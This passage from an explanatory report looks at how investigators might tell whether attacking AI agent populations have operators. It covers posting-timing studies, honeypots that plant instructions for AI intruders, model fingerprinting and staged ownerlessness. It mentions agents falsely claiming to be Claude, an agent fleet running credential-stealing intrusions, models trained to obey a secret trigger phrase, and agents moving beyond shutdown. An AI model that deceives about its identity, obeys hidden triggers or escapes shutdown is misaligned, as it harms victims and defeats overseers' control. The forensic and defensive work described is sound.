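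Li measured how regularly each agent posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. If an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours, the coefficient is about 0.2. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still four hours but the coefficient is about 1.3. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

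The data covered 55,932 agents over 14 days, but only 9,838 had posted the five times needed for classification. Of these, Li classified 15.3 percent as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided. None of the six viral episodes Li examined clearly started with an autonomous agent.

Li tested the classification against a 44-hour shutdown that followed a security breach. Agents could return only after somebody reconnected them. Of those that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. (The overall figure is lower than 54.8 percent, presumably because it includes agents with too few posts to classify.) This fits Li's explanation, since people closely involved with their agents would have noticed the shutdown sooner. But the agents Li calls autonomous also had owners who had to reconnect them. The security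 company Wiz had found about 17,000 human accounts behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents.

Three studies also give reason to doubt that irregular timing reveals a human. Li found no association between an agent's timing and either promotional content or the characteristics of its owner's Twitter account. Li concludes that these signals measure different things, but the result does not support the timing rule. *Form Without Function* (2026) found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active Moltbook agents it examined, and took their very short gaps as a sign of automation. It counted comments as well as posts, whereas Li excluded comments because they depend on what others write. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a comparison of six web-browsing agents, attributes differences in timing mainly to the design of the agent system and warns that timing may change with the task or website.

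Li's rule could easily misclassify an ownerless agent. If the agent ran on an office computer and posted every hour from nine until somebody switched the machine off at five each day, its coefficient would be about 1.8, and the rule would classify it as human-influenced.

Plainly automatic timing does not show that an agent has no owner. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes a Moltbook account called eudaemon_0 that made 6,224 comments in eleven days, with nearly half of the gaps between them shorter than five seconds. No human could have typed them at that rate, but the agent was building a security tool for a user it worked for.

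### Decoy servers

Investigators can also set up honeypots, which are decoy computers that look vulnerable and record whoever attacks them. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, built to detect AI agents. Its login message and some of its files contained instructions addressed to a language model, such as a request to enter a meaningless command.

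An ordinary attack program wouldn't understand the instruction. A human could follow it but would usually need several seconds to read it and type a reply, whereas the researchers' test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. An intruder that followed the instruction that quickly was therefore probably an AI agent.

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks and eight potential agents. One of the eight followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov suspect a person was typing. Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, has a chart that runs to December 2025 and lists 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, three of which also passed the timing test.

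Fewer than one interaction in a million with Palisade's decoys came from a potential agent. The true share could be higher, because the decoys cover a tiny part of the internet and miss any agent that ignores the instructions planted in them. Developers increasingly train their models to ignore such instructions. Palisade's researchers also tried to make the agents reveal their original prompts, which might have contained an operator's goal. This worked less often in their tests than making an agent run a command, and it failed with the one fast intruder they describe in detail.

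*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that don't rely on planted instructions. One withholds valuable credentials until the intruder explains a software change in writing, and the researchers then compare the style with samples from known models. They also try to identify the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Some harnesses mask passwords to hide them from the model, so an agent that tries to log in with a masked password reveals that it is using one.

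The method identified the right model among 15 about 90 percent of the time, and the right harness among four in 92 percent of runs. When the researchers told six models to give false names, the names became unreliable, but the models' writing still helped to identify them.

Identifying the model can narrow the search for an agent's origin. If attacks in ten countries all come from one company's unreleased model, investigators know which company to ask about lost weights. If they come from a popular open-weight model, almost anyone could have launched them. Pasquini and colleagues make clear that they are trying to infer what carried out an attack, not who was behind it.

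Mittelsteadt and colleagues want existing honeypot operators to start collecting data on agents. The data would help investigators judge how common attacking agents are, but not how many of them have owners.

### Asking the agents

In October 2026, researchers put the question to some agents directly. The agents had been trying since 28 September to collect data from Amap, a map service owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, including the share of visitors who used each entrance to Chengdu Zoo. A volunteer group called the Swarmchasers published a report about the agents while they were still active, and some of them appeared to have read it.

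The researchers then added text to the page that human readers couldn't see. The text invited agents to write to an inbox and asked which model they were, what their task was and who operated them, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*. One replied that it was Claude, made by Anthropic. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that another explained its task but declined to give further details of its system, citing security.

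The agents' claim to be Claude was probably false. The Swarmchasers thought the writing was unlike Claude's and suspected that the agents had received instructions written for Claude Code, which tell a model to use that name. Some models also misidentify themselves when asked. Tencent's Hy3 said it was Claude in 29 of 36 attempts, according to Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026).

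The technical evidence was more reliable. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that the agents sent their results to public inboxes, and that the researchers traced 15 of the 16 they could read to Tencent's cloud service. One request reached an inbox a second after the inbox was created and 35 seconds before the inbox's address appeared anywhere public, so it must have come from the system that created the inbox.

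Requests also passed through a proxy (an intermediate server) called "hysandbox-ats", which seemed to point to Tencent's Hunyuan models. But as Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) noted, anyone can rent space on a cloud service, and whoever runs a proxy chooses its name. Tencent later acknowledged the agents but said it had been using them to evaluate other companies' models, according to The Indian Express's *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. If Tencent's account is true, the evidence identified the correct deployer, although the proxy's name suggested the wrong model.

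An agent's reply that nobody operates it would be equally weak evidence. An operator could have told it to say that, and an agent with no instructions about its owner might guess.

### Staged ownerlessness

A criminal or a government could try to avoid blame by making a population of agents look ownerless. They could install the weights on victims' machines, send no further instructions and leave behind a prompt that looked like a laboratory test gone wrong. They could also let the agents spend all their income on computing. If the agents earned $10,000 a month, the operator would give up $120,000 a year. That would defeat the purpose of a fraud but would be a small expense for an intelligence agency. Payment records that show no money reaching an operator are therefore better evidence that no criminal is involved than that no state is.

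The possibility of staging limits how much even a large amount of evidence can shift the odds. In the worked example, without staging, all four items would occur together in about one in 14,000 campaigns with an operator. If one operator in a thousand staged all four, the evidence would be only about 640 times as probable without an operator as with one, and the final odds that there was no operator would be about 1 to 16 instead of even. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't help much, because a competent operator would stage that too. Investigators would need something the operator could not easily produce, such as a developer's confidential record of an escape, made before the attacks.

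An operator could also keep a hidden way to regain control. For example, they might train the model to obey a secret phrase, then post that phrase on a public website when they wanted the agents back. Investigators could study a captured copy of the model for months without guessing the phrase.

Some operators appear absent without trying to. CloudSEK, a security company, describes a man who gave tasks to a fleet of AI agents over the messaging service Telegram. The agents carried out entire intrusions unattended and sent him stolen credentials, keys to cryptocurrency wallets and income from mining. Someone watching only the agents between two of his messages would not have seen anyone giving them orders. CloudSEK learned how the operation worked from files he had left in his working directory, including transcripts of the agents' sessions.

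### Never owned or abandoned

A population that escaped from a lawful test never had an operator, but by the time investigators find it, its copies may have the same weights and tools, on the same kinds of stolen machine, as those that a criminal launched and lost. The original prompt could help tell the two apart, since an order to steal card numbers suggests a criminal. But the copies may have rewritten or lost it, and a criminal may have described the theft as a security test, as GTG-1002's operators did.

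Sceptics point out that people set the goals of the agents in the 2026 incidents, as Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* reports. This is a fair objection to saying those agents had their own agenda, but a person who sets an agent's goal may later lose control of it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, gives the example of an agent that moves to outside computers, where nobody could switch it off.

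Defenders can remove copies of an agent without knowing whether they ever had an operator, but prosecutors need to know, because a criminal charge depends on what the person who launched the agent intended. Whether there was an operator also matters for prevention, since better containment of company tests would not stop criminals from losing control of their own agents.

It is more urgent to distinguish an abandoned population from one with a silent operator, who can come back. For example, a population is not abandoned if its operator is a fraudster who is serving three years in prison and remembers the password.

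### When to look for an operator again

Investigators who decide that a population has no owner should write down what would change their minds. The clearest sign of an owner would be somebody collecting the money, even after a long wait, as the holders of the stolen Bitfinex coins eventually began to do. Another would be a seller who offered access to the infected machines and proved they had it by making a particular copy carry out a buyer's request.

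A command with a valid cryptographic signature would be stronger evidence still. Some malware accepts only commands signed with a secret key, and only someone with the key could sign them. Investigators would have to check that the key wasn't stored on the infected machines, where a copy of the agent could use it.

Evidence of an operator can restore the presumption quickly. Suppose an investigator thinks the population is as likely to be ownerless as to have an operator, and then traces a large payment to a private individual. If such a payment is 50 times as probable with an operator as without one, the odds that the population is ownerless fall to 1 to 50, or about 2 percent. The investigator would still have to show that the recipient was not a mule or a paid helper.

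Somebody might also take control of a population of copies that had no owner, as anyone could once have done with the PlugX worm for seven dollars. A signed command in November would then show that the copies had an operator that month, but not that the same person was behind the frauds they committed in March.
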